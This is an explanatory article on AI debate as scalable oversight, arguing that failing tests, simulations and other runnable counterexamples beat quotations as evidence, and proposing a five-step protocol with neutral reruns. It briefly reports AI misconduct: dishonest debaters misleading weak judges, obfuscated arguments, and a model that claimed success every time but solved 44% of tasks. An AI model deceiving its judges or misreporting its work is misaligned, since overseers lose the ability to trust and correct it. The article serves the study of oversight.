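# Failing Tests, Simulations and Other Executable Counterexamples as Evidence in AI Oversight Debates

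## What is an oversight debate, and why are quotations weak evidence about a whole codebase or plan?

In an oversight debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer or a piece of work is sound, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides. The procedure is meant for checking work that the person responsible for it cannot check alone. The work may be too long for the judge to read, such as a codebase of several hundred thousand lines, or it may require knowledge the judge lacks. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. A judge who would not find a mistake alone may still recognise it when a capable opponent points it out.

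The artifact is the work under debate, such as a codebase, design or plan. The proposer is the debater that produced or defends it. The critic examines it and may claim that it is flawed.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the first version of the idea. In a zero-sum game, two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides who won. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of a full comparison of the two places. Because strong opponents chose each step,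 the line is some evidence about the arguments they had no time to make.

The verdict can also serve as a training reward. The developer trains the models to win debates, hoping that honest argument will be the best way to win, and can then use the proposer's answers without holding a debate each time. The judge's mistakes matter more when they affect training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed work is rewarded, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

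### Consultancy

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs, in which raters who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. Ordinary chatbot use is similar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy.

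In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters and questions about short stories, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer so often. They also ran an "open" version in which the consultant picks its own answer. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, which is a bad property for a training signal.

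Debate has a mixed record. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that it did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate raised one model judge's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while another judge's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not significant at the usual threshold. The kind of evidence debaters can show the judge may partly explain these results.

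### What a quotation guarantees

Irving and colleagues saw that some questions would be too large to show a human in full. They proposed letting the debaters reveal small pieces, with a rule that no revealed piece can be false. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using as judge a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the experimenters picked the pixels at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

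The lies that still worked clustered on the digits 8 and 9, so that a 5 could pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. According to Irving and colleagues, this was probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest debater could have refuted "it is an 8" by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow that, so the judge reached the wrong answer even though every pixel revealed was genuine.

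Quotation applies the same device to text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments), which the judge could not read. A debater could put a passage between quotation tags, and a tool marked it as verified if it matched the story. The judge was told to trust only verified passages. Michael and colleagues had used a similar rule with human debaters, who could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

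Verified quotations worked well as evidence about stories. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, model judges did worse, since a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did better with quotations alone than with both, so in that setting the quotations were better evidence than the debaters' own arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) built on the same hidden-story design.

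The tool guarantees only that the quoted words occur in the text. It does not guarantee that they matter, that the debater has not left out relevant context, or that several quotations together support the conclusion drawn from them. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, which happened in 12% of debates, and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 67% of the failed debates, the correct debater had picked poor quotations. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the consultant avoided quoting the key passage and the judge could not get them to reveal it.

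Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would seldom settle the answer. But the source was still a short story. In a codebase of 100,000 lines with 40 characters per line, the same allowance of 500 characters per round would reveal only 1/8,000 of the text. A debater could ask for a larger allowance, but the judge's reading time is limited.

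Another difference is that nobody hides the code from the judge in a real review, which is why Kenton and colleagues call the hidden story an artificial limit. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain on stories came from fetching evidence. A judge who already has access to every file needs help working out what the files do together.

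### Local and global flaws

A local flaw can be seen in one part of the artifact. For example, if a function divides by zero when a list is empty, a debater can quote the function and point the judge to the line. A global flaw is a failure of the whole artifact that can't be seen by reading any single part alone.

Suppose an online shop has an order module and a payment module. The order module sends a payment request, and if no reply arrives within five seconds, it sends the request again. The payment module charges the card whenever a request comes in, and replies once the bank confirms. A reviewer who reads either module alone finds nothing wrong, because retrying after a timeout and charging on request are both ordinary practice. But if the bank takes six seconds to answer, the order module sends a second request and the customer is charged twice.

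In a debate where the judge sees only quotations, the critic quotes the retry and the charge. The proposer replies that a gateway between the two modules discards duplicate requests, and quotes the gateway. The critic then quotes the line that gives each retry a new number, so the gateway will not recognise it as a duplicate. The proposer quotes a configuration file that makes the gateway compare order numbers instead. Even if all five quotations are accurate, the judge still does not know whether a customer can pay twice, because that depends on how the five passages work together and on whether a passage neither side quoted changes the result.

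Quotations can still provide evidence of global flaws. If one module writes distances in kilometres and the next reads them as miles, quoting the two lines side by side makes a strong case. But code in between might convert the units, and no quotation can show that such code does not exist.

Plans can also have global flaws. A hospital evacuation plan can give every ward a sensible route and departure time and still send too many people down one staircase at once. Irving and colleagues worried about a general form of this problem, that a debate follows one line of argument while many judgments require combining several lines of evidence. They suggested that one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about more complex cases, which include codebases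 because modules do not combine by addition.

### A dispute that shrinks to one input

The best-known hope for large artifacts is that the debaters will narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it quickly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with code review. One AI system writes a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a codebase), and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function on that input step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that a library call behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then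 settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the pull request.

This example is a thought experiment, not a measured result. The documentation passage that the author quoted is real, and a quotation tool would have marked it as verified, but it describes the wrong version. The reviewer's opening claim was about what one function returns on one input. If the judge could run that function on the production setup, the exchange about traces, documentation and versions would be unnecessary.

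The narrowing also works only if the critic knows where to start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study a case where the critic doesn't, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard subclaims, and the honest opponent cannot find the false one even when both sides know that it exists. A global flaw can leave an honest critic in a similar position even when the proposer is honest. The critic of the online shop may have watched it charge a customer twice and not know which module is to blame, but can still show the failing run.

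A judge with only words to go on can be misled even when the dispute is about a single input. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the NYU Alignment Research Group describes two small pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a Python function gives on one input. They heard a debate or a consultancy and could search the web, but they could not run the function, which would have settled the question in a fraction of a second. One consultant had to defend a wrong output for a function that counts sentences beginning with "I", applied to the text "Hello world", and appealed to an "abstract evaluative condition" inside the function. That judge was not fooled, and judges were right in most sessions (8 of 10 debates in each pilot, and 19 of 20 consultancies overall). The group concluded that its models lied too clumsily for the results to be much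 evidence about debate. It worried more that a better liar could, in principle, invent a consistent alternative meaning for the Python language, and a judge without programming knowledge would have nothing to check it against.

### Evidence that runs

Khan and colleagues expected evidence to take other forms outside reading comprehension, such as simulators and experimental data. For code and plans, the natural form is an executable counterexample. This is an input or scenario, with the means to run it, on which the artifact violates a claim made about it. Four kinds are common. A failing test is a short program that puts the artifact into a chosen situation and compares what happens with what should happen. Programmers call it an integration test if it exercises several modules at once. A fuzzing crash comes from a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs until one makes it fail.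 A simulator run plays a plan or design forward in a model of its surroundings and records where it breaks down, as when the hospital staircase fills. A model checker's trace is a step-by-step path to a forbidden state, found by a program that explores the reachable states of a formal model of the design.

The first two usually run the artifact itself, but the others often run a model of it, which the judge also has to trust.

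For the online shop, the critic would set up a stand-in for the bank that waits six seconds, place one order, and count the charges. A judge can understand that one order was charged twice without reading any of the five passages. Running the test combines the modules, which the judge could not do. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar in debates over solutions to programming-contest problems. When the critic helped the judge reject wrong solutions, it did so by offering concrete grounds, such as an input on which the code fails. However, those were single programs that the judge could read in full, which is much easier than judging a codebase.

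This evidence can refute the proposer's claim but cannot prove it. S(x) means "the artifact behaves correctly on input x". The proposer claims that S(x) holds for every x, and the critic claims that S(x) is false for some x. A single such x proves the critic right, provided that the run is fair, meaning that it uses the real artifact and an input covered by the proposer's promise. The critic may need an enormous search to find that x, but the judge can check it with one run. Irving and colleagues describe the same division of labour in terms of complexity theory, where the class NP consists of questions of the form "does an x exist such that...?" for which finding x can be very hard but checking it is quick.

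The proposer has no comparable move. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine that tested a billion every second would need about 585 years to get through them. A real system's inputs also include timing, stored data and the behaviour of outside services, as the six-second bank shows. Ten thousand passing tests can make the proposer's claim more plausible, but an untested input may still break the artifact. To establish that the artifact never fails, the proposer needs an argument that covers all inputs at once, such as a mathematical proof, or a set of possibilities small enough to test completely.

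## What makes a run count as a counterexample?

No developer promises that a program will work on every possible input. A payment module need not do anything useful with a photograph sent in place of a card number. A claim about an artifact therefore has two parts, and Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, use both to define a counterexample. The conditions, H, fix which inputs the claim covers. The promise, P, is what should hold for those inputs. The claim is then

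H(x) ⇒ P(x), for every x

or in words, "whenever x meets the conditions, the promise holds for x". A counterexample is an input x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false.

If an input x doesn't satisfy the claim's precondition H, nothing that happens on x can refute the claim. Suppose a function returns the average of a list of numbers, and its documentation limits it to lists with at least one number. An empty list makes it divide by zero and crash, but this doesn't refute the claim about the function, which doesn't cover empty lists. A critic who wants to use the crash has to attack a different claim, for instance that the rest of the codebase never passes an empty list to this function.

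The definition also lets the proposer answer any bad input the critic finds by saying that H never included it. Each such reply weakens the claim, and after enough of them it covers only the inputs on which the artifact happens to work. Both sides therefore need to write down H and P before anyone runs anything.

### From a failed test to a broken promise

A run gives the judge much less than "H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false". It gives one word, "fail". To get from there to a counterexample, the judge needs four facts:

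1. The claim covers the input.
2. The run really produced the result that the critic reports.
3. The result breaks the promise.
4. The artifact caused the result, and the test did not.

The first is H(x\*). The other three come from breaking down "P(x\*) is false". P is a statement about what the artifact does, so the judge has to know what happened, what should have happened, and whether the artifact is responsible for the difference.

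Sinha and colleagues worked with programming contests, where it is easy to tell whether a run counts as a counterexample. A validator script checks the input against the contest rules. The benchmark itself runs the suspect program and compares its output with the official solution's. The model under test supplies only a short program that prints the input, so it has little chance to spoil the test. In a dispute about a codebase, there is usually no validator script or official solution, and the critic writes the test.

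Tests written by models are often faulty. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani et al., 2026) examined 994 tests that two tools had written for real bug reports in Python projects, using the small models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Of these, 435 did not properly reproduce the bug. In 258 of the 435, the problem was mechanical, such as the test environment breaking before the test could run (120 cases) or the test misusing a library (101). Another 158 supplied the wrong input, checked the wrong thing or never triggered the bug, and only 19 misread what the report asked for. The benchmark involved no opponent or judge, and stronger models make fewer of these mistakes. But a broken environment also produces an error message, which a judge who cannot read the code could easily mistake for a failure of the artifact.

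### Who decides what the right result is?

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether the result of a run is wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function, which returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable" for some behaviours and nothing for others. The oracle problem is that test inputs are easy to generate, but the right answers to them are often hard to work out.

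Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A critic presenting a counterexample needs a complete oracle, because a complete oracle rejects only faulty behaviour. A proposer who cites passing tests needs a sound one. Oracles cannot in general be both, but a debate about a counterexample requires only completeness, so an oracle that misses many bugs may still provide good evidence when it rejects something.

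Crashes and memory errors are the clearest cases. If a photo viewer opens a damaged file and starts reading memory that does not belong to it, we can tell it has failed without knowing what the photo should look like. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle because it rests on general knowledge that applies to nearly all programs. Fuzzing tools rely on it. There are exceptions, such as programs designed to find crashes, which are supposed to produce them.

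A written specification covers more. Barr and colleagues give an example from DAISTS, an early system for testing programs against formal rules. A stack is a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. Under the DAISTS rule, adding an item and then removing the top one leaves the pile as it was, unless the pile was already full, in which case it ends up one item shorter. If a full pile holds A, B and C, trying to add D and then removing the top item should therefore leave A and B. A program that ends with A, B and C has broken the specification, even though its answer looks sensible. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the program or the rule is wrong. Specifications also go out of date quickly, where they exist at all.

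Without a specification, a tester can compare the program with a trusted reference, a second program for the same job that other people wrote independently. If the two give different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong. The method is only as reliable as the reference. When Sinha and colleagues had models write their own slow but simple reference programs and search for disagreements, 35% of the attempts ended in a false counterexample, and in 86% of those the reference was wrong.

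Comparing two versions of the same program takes less work than specifying the correct output separately. Suppose a developer tidies up a payroll program without meaning to change any result, and afterwards one employee's net pay for the same month drops from 2,140 to 2,104. The old version serves as the oracle for the new one. This fails if the requirements changed in between. If the tax rate went up, for example, the lower figure may be correct. The comparison also misses any bug that both versions share.

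The last kind checks a relation that must hold between two runs, so the judge doesn't need to know the correct output of either. For the exponential function, eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1 for any a. If a program returns 1.35 for a = 0.3 and 0.75 for a = −0.3, the product is 1.0125, which is too far from 1 to be a rounding error, so at least one of the values is wrong. A program that returns 1 for every input passes this check, so passing it proves little. Such rules, which Barr and colleagues call metamorphic relations, also work outside arithmetic. For example, a search for "A or B" should never return fewer pages than a search for "A" alone.

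If none of these is available, a person has to look at the output and decide, and in an oversight debate that person is the judge. The automatic kinds are fallible too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

### Failing first, and for the right reason

A passing test is evidence that a change added a behaviour only if the same test fails on the old code. Suppose the proposer claims that a change makes an online shop refuse orders larger than its stock, and offers a passing test as evidence. If the test also passes on the old code, which refused nothing, it cannot detect whether the refusal exists, so someone has to run it on the old code first. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which models write tests from bug reports, counts a test if it fails on the code before the developers' fix and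 passes on the code after it.

In a debate, the critic can usually show only that the test fails on the present artifact, because there is no fixed version yet to show that it can pass. The critic can supply one by attaching a small repair that makes the test pass. If the repair changes only the suspected fault, the test was probably measuring that fault.

Checking that a test passes after the correct fix matters even with current models. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) gave several coding agents 340 bug reports and feature requests in eight programming languages. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one test that failed on the old code for 303 of them. For 270, at least one test failed on the old code and passed after the fix. For 222, it also left no tests failing after the fix, as the benchmark required for success. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 286, 235 and 192.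 So for 33 of Opus 5's tasks and 51 of Astra's, at least one test failed on the old code, but none of those failing tests passed after the fix.

One example involved ripgrep, a command-line search tool. The agent's test expected line numbers in the output, but the agent had not switched on the option that prints them, so the test failed both before and after the fix. Another involved Day.js, a library for handling dates. The bug report gave the date that triggered the problem and the expected output. Because that output was a relative time, such as "three days ago", the test also had to set the current time and enable the right plugins. The input x\* therefore includes the clock, the settings, the stored data and anything else that affects the result, as well as what someone types in, and the judge needs all of it.

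Even passing after the fix is weaker evidence than it seems. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that left out the brackets around certain denominators when printing a formula. Without its brackets, a/(1/b), which equals ab, becomes a/1/b, which equals a/b. The paper compares a real fix with a bad one that merely simplified the formula so that the brackets weren't needed, using three tests that all failed on the old code. The first test compared the printed formula with the exact correct one, and only the real fix passed. The second checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string, and both fixes passed. The third used the simplified formula as the expected answer, so only the bad fix passed.

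The same paper gives a reason not to let the proposer write the only test. When one agent wrote both the fix and the test, both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors had been independent. A plausible explanation is that the agent misread the report and carried the mistake into both.

Nobody needs a fixed version to compare the failure with the problem that was reported, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, built this comparison into a system that writes tests from bug reports. The system runs each new test in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the rest of the machine. If the test passes, it has not reproduced the bug, and the system revises it. If it fails, the system does not yet accept it. It compares the bug report, the test and the result of the run, two at a time:

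- Does the test exercise the function, the circumstances and the expected behaviour in the report?
- Did the run fail because of what the test checks, or because of something incidental such as a syntax error or a missing library?
- Does the failure look like the one in the report, with the same kind of error or the same wrong value?

Their example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that when a message's "extra tags" field held an empty string, the field became None, Python's marker for "no value", after Django stored and reloaded the message. The test creates such a message, encodes it, decodes it and checks that the field is still an empty string. If the test fails because the field is None, the failure matches the report. An error about Django's settings would also make the test fail, but it would not match the report.

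Zhang and colleagues measured how much review and repeated revision after each run help on a test-writing benchmark, using Qwen3-Coder. The full system produced a valid test for 56.88% of the reports, compared with 18.84% without those two steps. The experiment removed both steps together, so it doesn't show how much the review contributes by itself.

In a debate, the critic's written claim takes the place of the bug report. If the critic claims that customers pay twice and the run ends with "connection refused", the run doesn't show that they do. A judge who can't read code can often compare the claim with the output. The critic's opponent also gains by finding a mismatch, whereas ReProAgent reviews its own tests.

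### Shrinking the case

A fuzzing tool or a hurried critic may produce a failing case with hundreds of steps, most of them irrelevant. As with a codebase, the judge then has too much to read and no way to tell which parts matter. A program can remove most of the irrelevant steps, because testing each cut takes only one more run.

Delta debugging, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, shortens a failing input roughly as follows. If a shop's stock count is wrong after a log of 64 requests, the method cuts the log in half and replays each half. If one half still gives a wrong count, it discards the other half and repeats. If neither does, the failure needs requests from both halves, so it cuts the log into quarters and tries leaving out one quarter at a time, then one eighth, and so on. It stops when leaving out any single request makes the failure disappear. If a single request is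 to blame, six halvings are enough to find it. QuickCheck, a random-testing tool for the programming language Haskell, shrinks values as well as lists. Once it has found a failing input, it tries shorter lists and numbers closer to zero, and keeps each one that still fails.

Shrinking a failing input can replace the original failure with a different one. If the tool removes the request that logs the customer in, every later request fails, and a tool that accepts any failure will report "not logged in" as a smaller version of the stock error. Shrinking can also produce an input that the claim doesn't cover. The judge therefore has to apply the four checks again to the smaller case, and can then ignore the original.

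The smallest case is not always the easiest to read. Barr and colleagues describe research in which people judged test results faster and more accurately when the text in them resembled real language rather than random characters. A critic could reduce the stock-count error to a stock of 2 and an order of 1, which leaves 0 instead of 1. A stock of 10 and an order of 3 is easier to follow, because each number in the calculation can have come from only one place.

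### One order and one lost reply

Suppose the 64 requests are reduced to a single order in which one reply was lost. The fault resembles the double charge in the shop with the slow bank, but it affects the stock. The two functions and the critic's test are below.

```python
stock = {"kettle": 10}

def reserve(item, quantity):
    """Subtract quantity from the item's stock and confirm."""
    stock[item] -= quantity
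    return "confirmed"

def with_retry(send):
    """Call send. If no reply arrives in time, call it once more."""
    try:
        return send()
    except TimeoutError:
        return send()

def test_one_order_takes_three():
    reply_lost = [True, False]         # first reply lost, second arrives

    def order_over_network():
        reply = reserve("kettle", 3)   # the server subtracts 3
        if reply_lost.pop(0):
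            raise TimeoutError
        return reply

    with_retry(order_over_network)
    assert stock["kettle"] == 7        # fails: the stock is 4
```

The function `reserve` runs on the server and `with_retry` on the client, the part of the shop that places the order. The inner function `order_over_network` belongs to the test and stands in for an unreliable connection. This is what happens when the test runs:

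| Step | Stock | What has reached the client |
|---|---|---|
| The customer orders 3 kettles | 10 | nothing |
| The server handles the request | 7 | nothing |
| The reply goes missing | 7 | a timeout |
| The server handles the retry | 4 | nothing yet |
| The second reply arrives | 4 | "confirmed" |

Both functions match their documentation. `reserve` subtracted 3 each time the client called it, and `with_retry` called it once more after a timeout. But a timeout looks the same to the client whether the request or the reply got lost. If the request got lost, the retry is right and the stock ends at 7, but if the reply got lost, the retry takes three more kettles off the count.

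Rerunning the test from a fresh copy shows whether the result is real. The copy has to be fresh because the stock stays at 4 after the first run, so a second run without a reset would end at −2. To check whether the test is at fault, anyone can change the line `[True, False]` to `[False]` so that no reply goes missing. The stock then ends at 7 and the test passes, which rules out most ways the test could be broken. The critic can also attach a repair, such as numbering every order and having `reserve` ignore numbers it has already handled. If the original test then passes, the retry caused the failure.

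Two questions remain, and repeating the critic's test answers neither of them.

The test is a valid counterexample only if a reply can time out after the stock has changed. The critic can point out that `with_retry` exists because someone expected replies to go missing. The proposer might answer that the real server undoes any subtraction whose reply doesn't get through. If so, the test's stand-in does something the real system never does, H(x\*) is false, and the critic has shown nothing about the shop. The judge can ask for the setting that makes the server undo the subtraction, or for a run on the real setup with the connection cut after the subtraction but before the reply.

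The number 7 appears in neither function's documentation. Judged by `reserve` alone, two calls should remove six kettles, so 4 is correct. An expected count of 7 has to be based on a requirement for the whole shop, such as a sentence in its specification that each order reduces the stock by the quantity ordered, or on the proposer's opening claim. The critic could also compare two runs in which the same order, with the same confirmation to the customer, leaves 7 kettles on a good connection and 4 on a bad one. This comparison works only if connection trouble is not supposed to affect the count. If the shop's manual contains a line like "stock figures are estimates until the nightly recount", a count of 4 at midday may not violate any requirement.

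A single quotation can show that the specification contains a sentence about orders and stock. If there is no such sentence, the judge has to decide what a shop owner could reasonably expect, and more runs won't help with that.

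## How would a debate with runnable evidence be conducted?

Rerunning a test cannot settle every question about it, so a sensible procedure has a machine settle what it can and leaves the rest to the judge. The five steps below combine ideas from code review advice, test-writing benchmarks and the theory of delegated computation, and none of those sources tried all five together in a debate.

### The five steps

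1. The proposer fixes the version of the artifact, its environment and its claims before the critic submits anything. Otherwise the proposer could quietly repair the code after seeing the critic's test, or narrow the claim to escape it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has the same rule for a person questioning one model, where revising the claim or the records behind it starts a new review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of how to evaluate and run AI systems that write code, ties each verdict to particular versions of the artifact, the checking program and the environment, so a corrected artifact needs a new verdict. The judge should also compare the claims with what the client asked for, because no critic can refute a proposer who promises almost nothing.

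2. The critic names the claim that fails and submits the script, the input, the expected result and the source of that expectation. Naming the claim lets the judge compare it with the test, much as ReProAgent compares a test with a bug report. Naming the source stops the critic from inventing a requirement after finding an odd output. Jarmak uses the term "falsification artifact" for a test or other runnable item that a reviewer can use to challenge a claim.

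3. A machine that neither debater controls does a clean rerun. A debater's report of its own run is only a statement, and such statements can be wrong. In one set of 1,750 attempts by four models that Jarmak describes, one model handed in work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its attempts. If results vary, the machine repeats the run. A fault that appears in one run out of 20 has about a 5% chance of staying hidden through 60 runs. A rare failure could also come from an unreliable machine. If the critic has attached a repair, the machine should run the repaired version equally often for comparison.

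4. The proposer may contest only whether the claim covers the input, whether the expectation is stated where the critic says it is, and whether the environment is faithful to the real one. The clean rerun has already settled what happened. The proposer may not defend the rest of the code, walk the judge through it, or argue that the failure is rare, unless the claim itself allowed for rare failures. Each objection must come with something the judge can look up or the machine can run. No source sets exactly this rule, but it follows from the definition of a counterexample by Sinha and colleagues.

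5. The judge rules on the contested point and nothing else. If the proposer contests nothing, the counterexample stands. The proposer can then repair the artifact and submit the new version, which starts again at step 1.

The nearest tested arrangement to step 5 is in *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models fix real software issues and write machine-checked proofs that their fixes are correct. It involves no debate. After a submission passes the machine checks, a model judge decides, by majority of three independent votes, whether the submitted patch behaves like the version the proof covers. Across eleven runs with Claude Opus 4.8, the judge rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions (about 0.5%). The count alone does not show whether the machine checks had already removed nearly all the bad work or the judge was lenient.

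### The kettle dispute on the record

Here is how the dispute over the shop's stock could go. The details beyond the original test are invented.

| Step | Who | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | Version 7c1e of the shop, with production settings. Claim: every order reduces the stock by the quantity ordered. |
| 2 | Critic | This claim fails. Test attached. Input: one order for 3 kettles from a stock of 10, with the first reply lost. Expected stock: 7. Source: the claim itself. |
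| 3 | Neutral machine | Five runs, each from a fresh copy. Stock is 4 every time. With no reply lost, stock is 7. |
| 4 | Proposer | The input is permitted and the expectation is stated, but the environment is not faithful. The real server restores the stock when it cannot deliver a reply, and the test's stand-in does not. Setting attached. |
| 4 | Critic | Requests a run on the real server with that setting on, cutting the connection just after the server sends its reply. |
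| 3 | Neutral machine | Five runs on the real server. Stock is 4 every time. |
| 5 | Judge | Can a reply get lost after the server has reduced the stock, without the server restoring it? Yes. The claim fails. |

The real server in this example restores the stock only when it detects that sending failed, and it can't detect that a reply was lost further along the network. The judge doesn't need the critic to explain this, because the second run used the real server and the setting the proposer relied on. If that run had left 7 kettles, the proposer would have won the point, and the critic would have needed a different test.

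### What the judge reads

The judge no longer has to read:

- the two functions, or any other part of the shop's code
- the debaters' accounts of what the code does, line by line
- their competing quotations about how the modules fit together
- their reports of runs on their own machines

The judge still has to read:

- the claim, and the passage that the expected result comes from
- a plain description of the input
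- any part of the test that stands in for something real, here the inner function that loses the first reply
- the output of the clean rerun
- the proposer's objection and whatever came attached to it

For the kettles, this is about a page long. It gets longer with each stand-in, and a test of a payment system might need stand-ins for a bank, a courier and a tax office. A judge who cannot read code will depend on the proposer to point out any stand-in that behaves differently from the real thing, and the proposer has a strong incentive to do so.

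Code review without debaters can use the same division. Jarmak advises teams to list the claims a reviewer must establish before accepting a change, and to put a runnable check beside each claim that has one. The check might be a test, a replay of a recorded run or a sandbox result. Claims that still need expert judgement carry a mark. An explanation counts as evidence only if it makes one of the checks possible. In the shop's case, the claim about stock would sit next to a button that runs the lost-reply test, while a claim that the error messages are easy to understand would carry the mark.

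The evidence for such interfaces comes from people reviewing alone. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more when checking an AI's answer took less effort or the stakes were higher. But an easy check doesn't help if nobody runs it. In a controlled experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied too much on AI advice even when it came with explanations. They relied on it less when the interface forced them to think first, for example by asking for their own answer before revealing the AI's, though some overreliance remained. Participants rated the most effective versions worst. For software, Jarmak suggests replacing the question "Have you reviewed this?" with one that a reviewer can answer only by looking, such as which access rule changed and which refused request shows that the rule still holds. A check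 that takes one command can still be hard to run if it needs live data or a specialist's time.

### When the run is too costly to repeat

Some runs take weeks on a large cluster, so the neutral machine cannot repeat them. Suppose the critic and the proposer have each simulated a year of trade in the shop, about a million events, and the judge has only a laptop, which is too slow to rerun the simulation. The critic says 212 kettles are missing from the count at the end, and the proposer says none are.

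Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, solved a similar problem with an approach they call refereed delegation. In their setting, a client with a weak computer sends the same computation to several cloud servers and gets different answers. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain the idea behind the approach. If two parties start a program from the same state and end in different states, there must be a step that they enter with the same state and leave with different ones. The client only has to find that step and run it.

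A state is everything the program holds in memory at one moment, which may be far too much to send. Each party sends a hash of it instead, a short string computed from the data. Nobody knows how to produce two different states with the same hash, so once a party has sent one, it cannot swap in a different state later. The client, acting as referee, asks both parties for the hash at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half. If they differ, they diverged in the first half. The referee then asks for the midpoint of that half, and so on. With 16 steps it could go like this:

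| Round | Stretch in dispute | Midpoint | Hashes there | Stretch left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 16 | 8 | same | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 8 to 16 | 12 | different | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 8 to 12 | 10 | same | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 11 | different | 10 to 11 |

One party now sends the full state after step 10. The referee checks it against the hash both parties gave, runs step 11, and compares the result with the parties' two hashes for the resulting state, at least one of which is wrong.

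Each round halves the disputed part of the computation, so T/2ᵏ of the original T steps remain after k rounds. A dispute over about a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one over about a billion takes 30. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the same guarantee, that the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

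This replaces only the clean rerun. The referee learns what the simulation produced, but the judge still has to decide whether the simulated events were allowed and whether missing kettles contradict the claim.

### Halving applied to machine learning

Arun and colleagues adapted the method for a client who pays two companies to train the same neural network and gets back two different networks. The state, which is the model plus the extra data its training keeps, takes up many gigabytes. Hashing it took about 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is too long to repeat after every training step, so the companies save the state only at intervals. When they disagree, they rerun the first interval where their hashes differ and save more often within it, repeating this until they isolate a single training step.

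The companies send all the hashes at once because this is quicker than binary search with fewer than 100 saved points at each level. With 100 points per level, three exchanges narrow a million training steps to one, and the companies repeat only about 1% of the training. This takes a few terabytes of storage for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 20 points per level, it takes a few hundred gigabytes, but the companies repeat a little over 5% of the training.

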